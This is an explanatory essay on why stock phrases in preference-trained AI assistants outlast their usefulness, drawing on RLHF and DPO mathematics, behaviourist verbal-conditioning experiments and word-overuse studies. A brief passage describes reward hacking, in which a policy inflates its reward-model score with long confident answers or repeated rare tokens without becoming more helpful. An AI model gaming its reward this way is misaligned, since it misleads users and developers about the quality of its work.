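# Why stock phrases in reward-trained AI assistants outlive their purpose

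## What does it mean for an assistant's phrase to lose its function?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often reuse phrases like "great question", "it's not X, it's Y", and "wait, let me check". Developers train these systems partly on judgments of which answers are better. Those judgments depend on an answer's form as well as its content, so a phrase the judges liked can become a habit. Whether the habit lasts after the phrase stops being useful depends on what "useful" means.

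Suppose a user tells an assistant that a server has become slow, and the assistant replies, "It's not the CPU, it's the disk." Nobody had blamed the CPU, the server's main processor, so "it's the disk" would have told the user just as much. The user then writes back that a colleague does blame the processor and wants to order a faster one. The assistant repeats its sentence word for word, and now the first half is useful because it rejects something the colleague believes. If the sentence appears again in a closing summary, after everyone has accepted the point, the first half again adds nothing. The wording is the same all three times, so only the context shows whether the first half is useful. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar CPU example to sort uses of the Mandarin version of the phrase.

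### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. Repeating this step produces a whole answer, as Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The model learns to do this from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At that stage it can continue a document, but it has no settled habit of answering a user's question.

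An assistant picks up the habit of using stock phrases in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later assistants, on some 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. The training usually counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model isn't directly trained to write prompts. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on this kind of training, most example answers now come from other models. A new assistant can therefore inherit an opening line from an older one before anyone has rewarded the new one for using it.

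Next comes preference training. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one from scratch, so developers gather comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From such pairs they trained a reward model, which is itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. That number is the answer's score, written r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

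P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, it reduces −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and warns against treating it as a law of nature. Its main limitation for the study of phrases is that the comparison data record which answer won but not why, so the diagnosis and the compliment before it share the credit.

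Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer to a prompt; the reward model scores this answer, or rollout; and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Left alone, the process could drag the policy a long way from ordinary language, so developers subtract a penalty. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model (a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning), the aim is to maximise the average of

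r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If the policy gives an answer the same probability as the reference model did, the logarithm and the penalty are both zero. If it gives the answer twice that probability, the penalty is about 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it change more in ways that raise its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty treats stock phrases like any other text, so keeping a phrase that was already common in the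 reference model adds little to the penalty.

The whole answer also receives a single score, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If an answer opens with "great question", correctly diagnoses a server problem and earns a high score, the basic signal favours every token in it. Working out which parts deserved the reward is called credit assignment. When this is done imperfectly, a phrase that regularly appears in good answers can be reinforced even if it didn't improve them.

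Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible policy under the penalised objective determines the reward it came from. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward for an answer equals β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Two answers to one prompt share that extra term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a statement about the policy alone:

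P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

Developers can train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. This requires no separate reward model and no new answers during training. But it still raises or lowers the probability of whole answers, including whatever phrases they contain.

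Training in 2026 is more complicated than this sequence suggests. According to Lambert's textbook, leading assistants go through many rounds of training, and some developers first train specialist models and then distil them into one; Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, draws on nine such specialists. Much of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right, so no rater needs to look at the wording. The model typically writes out a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards its final answer, and a phrase in that text can be reinforced because what follows it is correct. "Wait, let me check" may therefore have a different origin from "great question", even if readers find them equally tiresome.

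### When a phrase counts as a tic

A verbal tic is a recurring expression with only a weak tie to what the context calls for. This definition follows *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review dated 1 October 2026. The weak tie matters more than the recurrence, because useful expressions also recur often in good prose. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, an explicit transition can help a reader through an argument, and reassurance may be just what someone needs after disclosing a painful event.

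Peng and colleagues trace the distinction between the two questions to Dell Hymes, who in 1972 separated how often speakers produce an expression from whether it suits the occasion. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a contribution to a conversation should be relevant and give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. In the server example, rejecting the CPU theory is irrelevant before anyone has proposed it, and rejecting it again after everyone has dropped it gives more information than needed.

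To put numbers on the difference, Wu and colleagues propose two measures, which they calculate separately for each model, language and subject area:

I = answers containing the phrase ÷ all eligible answers

U = answers containing at least one unwarranted use of the phrase ÷ all eligible answers

Response incidence (I) is the share of answers that contain a phrase, and contextually unwarranted incidence (U) is the share that contain an unwarranted use of it. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions. The first uses "it's not X, it's Y" in 300 answers, and annotators find an unwarranted use in 50 of them, so its I is 0.30 and its U is 0.05. The second uses it in only 120 answers, but 90 of them contain an unwarranted use, so its I is 0.12 and its U is 0.09. Ranking the assistants by I would put the first on top, even though the second has more answers with an unwarranted use.

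A computer can estimate I by matching text, but estimating U requires people, or some substitute for them, to read each phrase in context, and they will sometimes disagree. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to give annotators examples of both appropriate use and errors, and to report how well the annotators agree. Longer answers complicate both measures because they give any phrase more chances to appear. Comparisons with human writing are also difficult, because an encyclopedia article, for example, is a poor baseline for a support conversation. The review also separates final answers from visible chains of thought, because an opener that recurs in a chain of thought is weak evidence about what the user reads in the final answer.

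U is also incomplete, because the annotator judges only whether a phrase was necessary or appropriate for a reader, and a phrase can have other functions.

### What a phrase can do

The familiar function of a phrase is the communicative one, which is to inform or orient the reader. "It's the disk" informs the reader, while "There are two likely causes" orients them by preparing them for what follows. A phrase can do either without the assistant intending anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that chatbot sentences have meaning through ordinary linguistic conventions, even if chatbots have no mental states. On that view, one can ask whether "great question" tells the user anything without first settling whether the assistant was sincere.

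A phrase has a computational function if it helps the model reach an answer. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. Writing "wait, let me check" may therefore make a recalculation more likely, and the recalculation may catch an error. The phrase would then be useful even if no person read it. But the model might equally have reached the same answer without it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for example by deleting or blocking the phrase, and see whether accuracy drops.

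A phrase can also have a reward function, meaning that it raises the reward model's score. That score is only a proxy for usefulness, and the chapter on over-optimization in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how it can rise without answers becoming more useful. A policy can learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful. It can also learn to repeat rare tokens that do almost nothing except raise the score, because a numerical quirk of the reward model favours them. Scoring the same answer with and without a phrase shows whether the phrase has this function.

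Mannerisms that earn reward often help the reader too. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the signatures of over-optimized early chatbots, but also argues that style has real value for readers. An answer that puts the definition first and numbers the steps can be much easier to use than a wall of prose containing the same facts, so raters are right to prefer it. The problem starts when training keeps rewarding that format in answers that don't need it.

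### How a phrase comes loose

Detachment means that an assistant keeps using a phrase where it doesn't serve the function that first made it useful. A claim of detachment therefore requires evidence that the phrase once served that function and that it no longer does so in the case at hand. The rare tokens that exploit a faulty reward model don't meet the first condition for readers, because they never told readers anything. A phrase that was once useful can become detached in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

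**Spread** occurs when a phrase moves from contexts that call for it into contexts that don't. The phrase may still serve its function in the original contexts, and it may keep earning reward in both. To test for spread, a researcher could start with two matched sets of questions about slow servers, one in which the user wrongly blames the CPU and one in which the user blames nothing. An assistant that uses the phrase when it is needed will often reject the CPU as the cause in the first set and seldom in the second. If the rates are close, the phrase has little connection with its purpose. A single measurement like this shows misuse, but spread is a change over time. Showing it requires earlier versions of the model, or checkpoints saved during training, in which the phrase kept more closely to the contexts that called for it. Such records exist for the goblin metaphors that OpenAI traced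 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) to rewards for one "Nerdy" personality, and then found in answers without that personality.

In **persistence without reward**, an assistant keeps using a phrase after training stops rewarding it. Psychologists call the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward ends extinction, so persistence means that extinction is slow, partial or missing. This is easy to claim on bad evidence. If an assistant still says "great question" a year after release, despite irritating users, that is not evidence about extinction. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, ordinarily stay fixed while people use the finished product, so the assistant has done no learning that could weaken the habit.

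A proper test needs further training under known rewards. The researcher first scores matched answers with and without the phrase to confirm that it no longer raises the score, since developers may remove one source of reward and overlook another. The researcher then continues training and compares the phrase's rate with that in a second run that keeps the old reward. Fine-tuning data should contain no new examples of the phrase, or the model will relearn it from them. The researcher must also rule out a computational function, because a "wait" that helps the model reach correct answers is still rewarded through them, however the reward model scores the word itself. Comparisons between successive commercial models meet few of these conditions, and it can even be unclear which model is being tested. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the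 model behind one of its services without changing the name. Anyone who tracked a phrase across that date by name alone would have unknowingly compared two different models.

A phrase can lose its function because **its readers change**, even if the phrase and the contexts it appears in stay the same. A warm opening may strike people as attentive the first time and as machine-made the hundredth. The evidence for this has to come from readers. A study could show the same answers, with and without the phrase, to people at different dates or with different amounts of exposure to assistants, and measure whether the phrase's effect on them shrinks or turns negative. Wu and colleagues suggest supplementing stated preferences with tests of comprehension or behaviour, which would help here because a reader can find a phrase annoying and still be better informed by it.

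A phrase that has stopped working on readers in this way can keep its reward, because a reward model fitted to last year's comparisons gives the same answer the same score today, even if tastes have changed. Those comparisons also came from only part of the public. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A contractor compares answers to one prompt at a time, whereas a regular user sees the same opening in conversation after conversation. The two could therefore disagree about "great question" even if they had identical tastes.

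## How do listeners' reactions shape the way people talk?

Psychologists studied how approval changes people's wording long before anyone trained a language model on human judgments. The best-known theory comes from *Verbal Behavior* (1957) by B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who had studied how rewards shape what rats and pigeons do. He argued that speech follows the same principles, except that its rewards come through other people. A rat can get food from a machine by pressing a lever, whereas someone who asks for the salt needs another person to pass it. A reward in this sense, or reinforcer, is anything that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so a nod or a laugh can count as well as food.

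### Speech as behaviour that other people reward

Skinner classified utterances by what controls them much more than by their grammar. If a thirsty hiker says "water" to a companion who carries the bottle, the word is a mand, a request that names its reward. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* also uses thirst as an example, explaining that going without water makes water more rewarding and makes a person more likely to ask for it. If the hiker rounds a bend, sees a lake and says "water", the same word is a tact, an utterance evoked by something in the surroundings. In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the Functional Interdependence of Verbal Behavior with Multiaxial Radar Charts*, Skinner wrote that a mand lets the listener infer something about "the condition of the speaker", and a tact something about "the circumstances".

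Listeners reward a tact with thanks, attention and agreement. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* quotes Skinner's explanation that a tact "works for the benefit of the listener by extending his contact with the environment". The companion, for example, can now walk to a lake that only the hiker has seen.

Skinner also had a term, "autoclitic", for words that comment on the rest of what a speaker says. In "I think it's raining", "it's raining" reports the weather, and the speaker adds "I think" to show the listener how far to rely on that report. Many stock conversational phrases are autoclitics, including "to be honest" and "I believe".

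A tact stays accurate only while listeners reward it for fitting the facts. Suppose an angler's friends yawn at small fish and gasp at big ones. The angler has a reason to add a few inches to the next fish, since the friends will gasp whether or not the claim is true. Skinner called this kind of tact distorted. In the extreme case, the speaker invents the fish entirely, because the audience's reaction now controls the words instead of the event.

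Lanza and colleagues (1982), in *"Lying" in the pigeon*, produced a crude version of this with two birds. Each pigeon looked at a hidden colour and pecked one of four keys to report it. When the researchers started giving more grain for "red", the birds soon reported red when the colour was something else. The experiment shows that unequal rewards can distort a report without any intention to deceive, though pecking a key is very different from conversation.

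### Experiments with "mmm-hmm"

Joel Greenspoon tested a narrower claim, that a listener's murmur can change which words a person says. He asked people to say words in no particular order, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun with one group but not with a control group. The murmur increased the number of plural nouns (Greenspoon, 1955, summarised in Hoover and Deitchman, 1972). He questioned people afterwards and excluded those who had worked out the connection from the analysis, so the effect didn't seem to depend on speakers understanding it.

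*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes how a Harvard class soon repeated the experiment. Fifteen psychology students tested 17 fellow students, mostly in their rooms. As each speaker said 800 words, the experimenter stayed neutral for the first 100, rewarded either plural nouns or adverbs for the next 300, stayed neutral for another 100, and rewarded the other class of word for the last 300. Some experimenters rewarded a word by saying "mmm-hmm" or "good", and others by visibly writing it down. Plural nouns became more frequent in 13 of 14 speakers, with a median increase of 95%, and writing worked about as well as spoken approval. The overall pace hardly changed, so speakers were choosing different words rather than talking more.

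The students had more trouble with adverbs. Nine of 16 speakers said none during the neutral stretch, so the experimenters had nothing to reward. Six of the other seven came to use adverbs more often, by a median of 500%. Approval of this kind can multiply even a slight habit, but it can't reinforce a word that the speaker never says.

Verplanck (1955), in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, moved the method into ordinary conversation. He had 17 students talk for half an hour each with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who didn't know they were in an experiment. With most speakers, the student listened neutrally for ten minutes, agreed with or paraphrased every opinion for the next ten, and then disagreed or said nothing for the last ten. The median share of statements that were opinions went from 32% to 56% and back to 33%. To check that the rise wasn't just due to the conversation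 warming up, the students gave the other seven speakers agreement first, then silence, then agreement again. The medians were 57%, 30% and 60%. All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when the listener rewarded them, and 21 gave a smaller share when the reward stopped.

Verplanck's study is relevant to stock phrases because the students counted a statement as an opinion only if it opened with words like "I think", "I believe", "it seems to me" or "I feel". In Skinner's terms, they were rewarding an autoclitic. We can't tell from the counts whether the speakers gave more opinions or put "I think" in front of things they would have said anyway.

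A worse problem is how the students made the counts. They knew what result to expect, judged by ear what counted as a statement and disguised their tallies as doodles. Only one of them used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered whether they had made up their data and dismissed the idea "without hesitation", citing their previous work and the internal consistency of the data. He was probably too quick to dismiss it, because when Nathan Azrin and colleagues had students repeat the procedure in 1961, they found that many had departed from the instructions and some had invented data. The word-listing experiments are firmer evidence, since a plural noun is much easier to count than an opinion, although students ran some of those as well.

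### Had the speakers noticed?

A simpler explanation is that the speakers understood what the listener wanted and obliged. Researchers argued over this at length in the 1960s. Charles Spielberger questioned speakers more closely than Greenspoon had, and found that the increase came mainly from those who could say what the listener was rewarding. Donelson Dulany pointed out that a speaker could also be acting on a wrong guess. Someone who thinks that "mmm-hmm" means "stay on this subject" may go from diamonds to rubies to pearls, producing a run of plural nouns. In a brief interview, the speaker wouldn't mention plurals, so the researcher would record them as unaware.

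The Harvard results partly support each side. The students questioned 14 speakers after the plural-noun experiment. Twelve had noticed the murmuring or the writing, and six correctly named the class of word that prompted it. In a second experiment, students rewarded words to do with travel or with living things. Thirteen of 15 speakers noticed the reward, but ten of those 13 couldn't correctly say what it was for. Five of the ten named something close, such as "geographic locations" for travel, the sort of near miss Dulany had in mind. But a few speakers changed their words without reporting either the reward or the pattern, and according to the write-up, their behaviour wasn't strikingly different from that of the speakers who had caught on. The students asked speakers only one open question, what they could say about the experiment, so some guesses may have gone unreported.

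To avoid relying on interviews, Verplanck (1962) had people state their rule aloud during the task. *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants* describes students sorting 110 picture cards into two piles, where the hidden rule was that cards showing one object go right and cards showing several go left. Two groups had to state the rule they were following before placing each card. The experimenter then said "right" or "wrong", judging only the placement for one group and only the stated rule for the other. Once both groups had learned the task, he began calling some correct responses wrong to see what would persist. The students judged on their stated rule kept stating the correct one on 92% of trials but put the card in the correct pile on only 77%. Those judged on placement put the card in the correct pile on 72% of trials but stated a rule that would produce correct placements on only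 48%.

Verplanck took the second result to show that people sort better than their stated rules allow, but guessing could also explain it. There were only two piles, so a student with no useful rule would still be right about half the time. If students had a workable rule on 48% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 52%, they would be right 74% of the time, which is slightly more than they managed. The first result is stronger, because luck doesn't explain why people would keep announcing a correct rule and then not follow it. That result shows that approval can maintain a statement separately from the behaviour the statement is supposed to describe.

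Another experiment reversed the roles, which made obligingness a less likely explanation. According to an abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, a site that summarises research, two people believed they were experimenters whose job was to reward fluent speech in someone they heard over an intercom, but the voice was a tape. The tape played a fluent word when they asked for the next word in one particular form, and a halting word when they asked in any other form. The researchers repeatedly conditioned specific forms of request in both people. Two is a tiny sample, but these speakers had little reason to look for a rule about their own wording.

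Both sides in the dispute accepted that approval changes how often people use certain words, but they disagreed about how. The mechanism affects which other words also become more frequent. A speaker who guesses that the listener likes places will say more city names, whatever the listener meant to encourage.

### Chomsky's review and the replies

Noam Chomsky attacked the whole theory in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. His central complaint was that Skinner's terms have clear meanings in the laboratory but lose them outside it. If a visitor looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner could attribute the remark to some property of the picture, but he could do the same if the visitor had said that it clashed with the wallpaper. A theorist who has to hear the remark before deciding which property caused it hasn't predicted anything. Similarly, if the theorist explains why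 people keep talking to themselves in an empty room by saying that they must find it rewarding, "reward" becomes another name for whatever people do.

Chomsky also doubted that reward could explain how children learn a language. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* lists his objections: parents are unlikely to shape a child's speech as patiently as an animal trainer would, and some grammatical regularities, such as the link between a statement and the corresponding question, aren't visible on the surface of the sentences a child hears. The article concedes that Skinner overstated his case, but treats the textbook verdict that Chomsky won as too simple. Kenneth MacCorquodale had replied in 1970 that Chomsky's review attacked a mixture of behaviourist doctrines, including several that Skinner didn't hold, and that Skinner had offered a hypothesis to test rather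 than a finished explanation. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* notes that some credit the review with the rise of cognitive psychology, while Skinner's categories survived in practical work with children who have language delays.

The objection about grammar does little to weaken the "mmm-hmm" experiments, because everyone in them could already speak and the experiments tested which words they would choose. The experiments were also not circular in the way Chomsky described. The experimenter chose the murmur and the class of word in advance, and the murmur could have failed to make those words more frequent. Chomsky's warning does apply to looser claims. Someone who says that a friend's catchphrase persists "because people reward it" needs to identify the reaction and show that the catchphrase depends on it.

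### When listeners make phrases shorter

Listeners can also help speakers use fewer words by showing that they've understood. In experiments that Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published in 1964 and 1966, one person described a row of abstract figures so that a partner could put the same figures in the same order. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) reports that, over repeated rounds, the description of one figure shrank from "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "the martini". When partners could say "uh-huh", "which one?" or "got it", the average description went from ten words to two. Other speakers described the same figures to a tape recorder for a future partner, and their descriptions didn't get shorter.

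Greenspoon said "mmm-hmm" after a certain class of word whether or not it told him anything, but the partner said "uh-huh" after understanding a description. This let the speaker learn how much they could shorten the description and still be understood. Raters in preference training don't show a model how much it can shorten what it says.

Later experiments show how much speakers and listeners work together to settle on a description. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave pairs 12 figures that looked vaguely like people. Over six rounds, the speaker's descriptions fell from 42 words per figure to ten, and the number of turns fell from five to two. One pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) needed 54 words for a figure at first, 11 by the third round and four by the sixth. Speakers also dropped their hedges once they no longer needed to ask for agreement. A speaker might introduce a figure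 as one that "looks like an ice skater", then call it "the ice skater" after the partner had agreed.

Listeners affect how well people talk as well as how much they say. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) studied 63 pairs of strangers in which one person told the other about a close call. They distinguished generic responses such as "mhm", which would suit almost any story, from specific ones such as a wince as the truck rolls over. When a task distracted listeners from the content, they gave fewer responses, and the drop was largest for specific ones. The narrators then told their stories noticeably less well, especially at what should have been the dramatic ending. A listener can easily say "mhm" without following the story, so it is poor evidence that they followed it.

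People sometimes keep using a phrase after its original purpose has gone. Clark and Bangerter describe a version of the naming task in which the set included three shoes, so speakers had to call one of them "the dress shoe". After the researchers removed the other two, "the shoe" would have been enough, yet most speakers went on saying "the dress shoe". The more firmly a pair had settled on the name, the longer it lasted. With a new partner, speakers tended to drop it, whereas a mere habit would have carried over. Clark and Bangerter explain this as cooperation, because a sudden change of name would suggest that something about the shoe had changed. The word "dress" was no longer needed to tell three shoes apart, but keeping it showed the partner that the speaker still meant the same thing.

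Drawings go through a similar change. In *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues used a game like Pictionary, in which people drew things such as a theatre or Robert De Niro for a partner, without speech or letters. Over repeated rounds with a responsive partner, the drawings looked less and less like the things they stood for. In *Foundations of representation*, Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007) found that repetition alone didn't produce this change, which needed feedback between the people drawing and guessing. In another of their experiments, people who hadn't taken part in the exchange had trouble reading the finished signs. Their explanation is that information moves out of the sign and into its users' memory of how they have used it. A few lines can stand for De Niro if both players remember the fuller picture. In *Can iterated learning explain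 the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod reports that drawings didn't simplify in the same way when people took up earlier ones without interacting.

### When repetition wears a phrase out

The linguist John Haiman gives repetition a larger role in a 1994 essay on ritualization, which borrows an idea from the study of animal signals. Baring the teeth begins as preparation for a bite, and over time it becomes a threat that an animal can make without biting. Haiman argues that repeated speech changes in a similar way. Speakers run the words together as producing them becomes automatic, listeners respond less as they get used to them, and the expression becomes independent of its original purpose. "Goodbye", for example, is a shortened form of "God be with you", but few people who say it mean it as a prayer.

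This seems to conflict with the drawing experiments, in which repetition did little without feedback, but the two accounts cover different lengths of time and partly different changes. A player drawing for an unseen audience has good reason to keep the drawing clear, however often they repeat it. Haiman writes about whole communities over generations, where everybody has heard the phrase before, and much of the wear he describes happens in the listener.

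Linguists call the loss of meaning semantic bleaching. "Very" once meant "truly", and "going to" described movement before it also marked the future. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Lexical frequency and diffusion*, argues that frequent words are more likely to spread to new uses because they come to mind more easily. This suggests a loop in which speakers use a common word where it only roughly fits, which makes it more common still. Each loose use also gives listeners a little less reason to infer the original meaning.

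A phrase that has lost its original meaning through bleaching can still have a meaning or a use. "Going to" once described only movement and now also marks the future, as in "it's going to rain." "Goodbye" still closes a conversation. Because people expect a greeting, hearing one may tell them almost nothing, but its absence may tell them a good deal, as when a colleague walks past in silence.

A phrase that has merely become shorter can still inform listeners, unlike one that people use whether or not it applies. Suppose that one essay in five is outstanding, and that a teacher writes "excellent" on half of the outstanding essays and 5% of the rest. A student who knows these habits and sees the word can infer that the chance the essay is outstanding has risen from 20% to about 71%, since 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71. If the teacher becomes more generous and writes "excellent" on half of the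 outstanding essays and half of the rest, the chance stays at 20%. The word has kept its dictionary meaning and its length, but the student can no longer use it to judge whether an essay is outstanding. It might still cheer the student up.

By contrast, "the martini" lost six of the eight words in its first description, yet with four figures on the table, a partner who heard it could still go from a one-in-four guess to near certainty. A word count would not have shown this, and a stranger would have missed it too, because to them "the martini" means a drink. Wu and colleagues want annotators to judge unwarranted phrases in assistants' answers. Annotators who see only the latest answer are in the stranger's position, and may mark as empty a short phrase that the user and the assistant settled on twenty messages earlier.

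## How does a slight preference among raters become a strong habit in a model?

A rater in preference training gives much coarser feedback than Greenspoon's "mmm-hmm". Each judgment covers two whole answers, so a word the rater mildly likes may tip only a few choices in a hundred. Yet after training, a model can use some words dozens of times as often as before. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, counted words in a model's output before and after training, then tested whether people prefer texts with more of the words whose use had increased.

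### The words that rose

Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version had further training that included DPO on human preferences. The researchers took 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all published in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They dropped those under 40 words, cut the remaining 9,853 in half, and had both models continue each abstract from its first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is", which left a little over two million words from each version.

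| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" had the largest increase, at more than 8,300%, but that percentage is unreliable. A rate of 0.6 per million in a collection this size means one or two uses, so a couple more in the Base text could have halved the increase. The 29-fold increase for "underscore" is more reliable because the word went from a handful of uses to more than 200. The result for "radar" is a fluke of the sample, since several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct's continuations stayed on the subject while Base's didn't.

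Other researchers had named 32 words as typical of AI writing, including "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward found that 28 of them were more frequent in Instruct than in Base. They also compared Instruct's output with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base did, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did.

It is harder to show that preference training caused the increase, because Meta also trained Instruct to follow instructions, use software tools and behave safely. Juzek and Ward set these differences aside because nobody had shown that they lead to overused words. That reason is weak, given how Meta did its supervised fine-tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta generated candidate answers, used the reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned on these along with other data, some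 of it synthetic. Raters' taste and the vocabulary of whichever model wrote the examples could therefore have influenced Instruct before DPO began.

Some developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a word becomes common. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) prompted 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then gave the same prompt about 200 times to the copy from each stage of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never produced "serendipity". After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and then DPO reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. In this case, the word became common when the model was trained on example answers, and less common during preference training.

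Across 96 such requests, Parikh found that SFT moved answers the most towards those other models give. But one-word answers reveal little about style, and part of that shift is just the base model learning to answer at all. Which stage has the largest effect also depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two related models that went through the same three stages and found that one lost its variety mainly in SFT and the other in DPO. Repeating Juzek and Ward's word count on OLMo's published stages would show how much of the rise in "underscore" occurred at each stage.

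### Do raters like these words?

For the rating experiment, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in vocabulary and little else. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded texts outside 90 to 110 words, as well as any that contained one of 21 words such as "delve", because of the backlash against those words. They scored each of the 8,710 texts left by adding up how much the frequency of its words had risen from Llama Base to Llama Instruct, so one "underscore" counted for far more than a string of ordinary words. For 30 of the original abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

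The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All came from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often hire raters there. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers kept 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the marker words 52.4% of the time.

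Coin flips would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, according to Juzek and Ward's main test. But that test assumes the ratings are independent, although they came from only 213 people, who each judged up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same average and a very large test statistic, 33.2, but that statistic compares the average with zero rather than with the 50% expected from coin flips. The regression's numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, short of the usual significance threshold of about two.

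A slight preference is therefore plausible but less certain than the main test suggests. It is also a preference for texts with many marker words over texts with few, so any single word probably has a smaller effect. Other features, such as constructions like "It's not about X, it's about Y", might also have influenced the raters, although Juzek and Ward saw no clear pattern of this when they read the pairs.

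They offer several reasons why raters might like such words. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat "underscore" as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How training multiplies a small edge

Suppose the preference is real and the reward model reproduces it exactly. Training can still turn it into something much larger. For a given prompt, the penalised objective from the first section asks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

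Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. If the policy is already the best possible, no such move can improve the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its worth is the derivative of the objective:

r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof in a few lines. Setting this expression equal to the same constant for every answer and solving for π(y) gives the formula on which Rafailov and colleagues built DPO:

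π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

In words, one multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Now take two answers that are identical except that one contains a certain phrase, and let the version with the phrase score δ higher. Dividing one probability by the other removes the rescaling:

new odds of the phrase = old odds × exp(δ / β)

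The odds are the probability of the version with the phrase divided by the probability of the version without it. β is usually a small fraction, so dividing the edge by β makes the edge several times larger, and the exponential then magnifies it again.

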